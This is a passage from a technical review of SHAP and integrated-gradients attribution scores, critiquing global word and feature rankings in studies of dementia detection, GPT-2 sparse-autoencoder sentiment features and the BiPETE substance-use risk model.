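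Some of this disagreement may arise because the SHAP scores come from one model, while the integrated gradients scores are averaged over five. Within the one model, the SHAP scores of "cookies" mostly have the same sign, since the size of their signed mean is 84% of their mean absolute score, compared with 38% for integrated gradients over five models. The word's direction may therefore be fairly steady within each model but change with retraining. Running SHAP on the other four models would test this.

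SHAP gave related words opposite signs. "Reach" counted toward dementia and "reaching" against it, as did "dry" and "drying". The researchers conclude that the sign of a single word is not stable linguistic evidence. They are equally cautious about "uh", which the model treats as evidence against dementia even though hesitations can be a symptom of cognitive impairment.

#### Deletion and insertion

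Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also tested the scores by masking and restoring words. They compared the main model with two ordinary BERT classifiers, one of which was given the same template text. The table shows results for the top 20% of words in each transcript. Positive values mean that the words supported a prediction of dementia, as their scores implied.

| Model | Deletion, supporting words | Insertion, supporting words | Deletion, absolute ranking | Insertion, absolute ranking |
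|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word model | 0.006 | −0.035 | −0.094 | −0.190 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.014 | 0.081 | −0.132 | 0.008 |
| Ordinary classifier with template | 0.043 | 0.079 | −0.221 | −0.019 |

For the masked-word model, restoring the supporting words lowered the probability of dementia, which suggests that their scores were wrong. The ordinary classifiers did better on this insertion test. The template alone can't explain the difference, because one of them also used it. The deletion results for supporting words are weak for all three models, at about one standard deviation across seeds or less.

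The paper's main text describes the results for the absolute ranking as similar, but the two ordinary classifiers' deletion scores changed from positive to negative. Masking the words with the largest absolute scores raised the predicted probability of dementia, because many of those words counted against it. As in the comparison of signed and absolute scores on RoBERTa, the deletion score improves only when the probability moves in one direction, so the negative scores do not make the absolute ranking worse. For the ordinary classifier, masking the top 20% of the absolute ranking moved the probability by 0.132, about nine times as far as masking the top supporting words.

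The test has no comparison with random masking, so part of the movement may come from the masks themselves. The model might classify a transcript full of gaps as impaired speech. By the published definitions, deletion and insertion should give identical results, since restoring the masked words recreates the original transcript. The results differ, so the insertion test must have started from some other text. The test also used a separate ranking for each transcript, so it did not directly test the list of 163 words. Removing "okay" from the 12 transcripts that contain it would be a quick check of the list's most extreme entry.

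The small test set affects even the comparison of the models. The masked-word model was 82.9% accurate and the other two were each 80.8% accurate, a difference of one transcript in 48.

### Global scores for features inside a language model

The same problems arise when the features are not words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a language model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, and they usually name it after the texts that activate it most. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested how well SHAP ranks these features.

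In one study, researchers trained two simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from SST-2. The classifiers' inputs came from a sparse autoencoder, which represented GPT-2's state at each sentence's last token as 32,768 features. One classifier was a weighted sum of all the features, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of them. The researchers used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to these classifiers. As a check, they switched off individual features inside GPT-2 and measured how the gap between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

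The researchers computed each feature's global score as its signed mean over 2,000 sentences and ranked features by the size of this mean. For each of 100 sentences, they combined the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores, then measured how well each kind of score predicted the effects of switching these features off. The table gives the average rank correlations, where "size" ignores signs and "direction" includes them.

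| Features compared | Classifier | Size, local | Size, global | Direction, local | Direction, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | weighted sum | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| All candidates | neural network | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Active ones only | weighted sum | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Active ones only | neural network | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

When all 116 features are considered, local scores look far better than global scores at predicting the size of the effects. Much of this advantage is trivial, because only about 23 features are active in an average sentence and removing an inactive one changes nothing. Local scores reflect this because they depend on the sentence, while a feature can have a high global score even when it is inactive. Among active features, global scores predicted effect size about as well as local scores for the weighted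 sum and clearly better for the neural network. Global word lists have the same limitation. For example, "superb" can deserve its place at the top of a list and still have no effect on a review that doesn't contain it.

The global scores did badly on direction even among active features. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. For the weighted sum, their formula suggests a more specific cause. The global score of feature $j$ is

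$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight, $\bar x_j$ its average activation in the 2,000 sentences and $\mu_j$ its average in 100 background sentences. Both samples come at random from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is only sampling error, and its sign is a matter of chance. The size of the score still contains some information, because features with large weights and variable activations tend to have larger errors. This would explain why the global scores predicted size but not direction. All 100 test sentences share the same background sample, so one unlucky draw could also produce the consistently negative correlations.

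If this is right, a feature's signed scores average to roughly zero over all sentences, as they do for word counts, and averaging only over sentences where the feature is active would avoid the problem. The study did not test that average or the mean absolute score.

The study used SHAP to explain the two classifiers, but its check measured GPT-2's preference between two words. The researchers chose this check because they wanted to know which features matter to the language model. However, even a perfect explanation of a classifier could fail the check if the classifier and GPT-2 use the features differently. The results cover one small model, one layer and one task.

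A final experiment used pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the researchers added a short clause with a sentiment word, SHAP distinguished the changed features from other, randomly chosen features fairly well, scoring 0.79 where chance is 0.5. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, SHAP scored 0.52, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

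### Dropping tokens whose sign changes

Some researchers deal with inconsistent signs by leaving the affected tokens off the list. Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues (2025) did this for *BiPETE*, a transformer that predicts whether patients with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder will develop an alcohol or drug disorder. Its tokens are health-record codes for diagnoses, medicines and abnormal test results, which it processes in sequence like words.

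They computed integrated gradients and averaged each token's scores in two groups: patients whom the model correctly predicted to develop the disorder ($A_{TP}$) and patients whom it correctly predicted not to ($A_{TN}$). If the two averages had opposite signs, they excluded the token as inconsistent. They ranked the others by the ratio

$$RC = \frac{A_{TP}}{A_{TN}}$$

and read a ratio above 1 as a sign of higher risk and a ratio below 1 as a sign of lower risk.

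The exclusion removes tokens that raise the predicted risk in one group and lower it in the other, much like "but" in film reviews. Unlike a weighted sum of tokens, a transformer can learn such effects, so the rule may discard much of what the transformer adds. Leaving out patients with wrong predictions has a similar drawback, because it removes the cases where misleading tokens cause errors.

The rule is also unstable near zero. Suppose a token averages 0.05 in the first group and 0.0005 in the second. Its ratio is 100, which puts it near the top of the list. If noise changes the second average to −0.0005, the token disappears from the list. Some published ratios are large enough to suggest small denominators. In the smaller group of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, for example, the ratio is 138 for the painkiller hydrocodone and 270 for nerve disorders of the lower limb.

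The ratio can mislead even when both averages have the same sign. A token that averages −0.4 in the first group and −0.1 in the second lowers the predicted risk in both, but its ratio is 4, so the rule would label it an indicator of higher risk. Reporting the two averages side by side would avoid this, and no tokens would need to be excluded.
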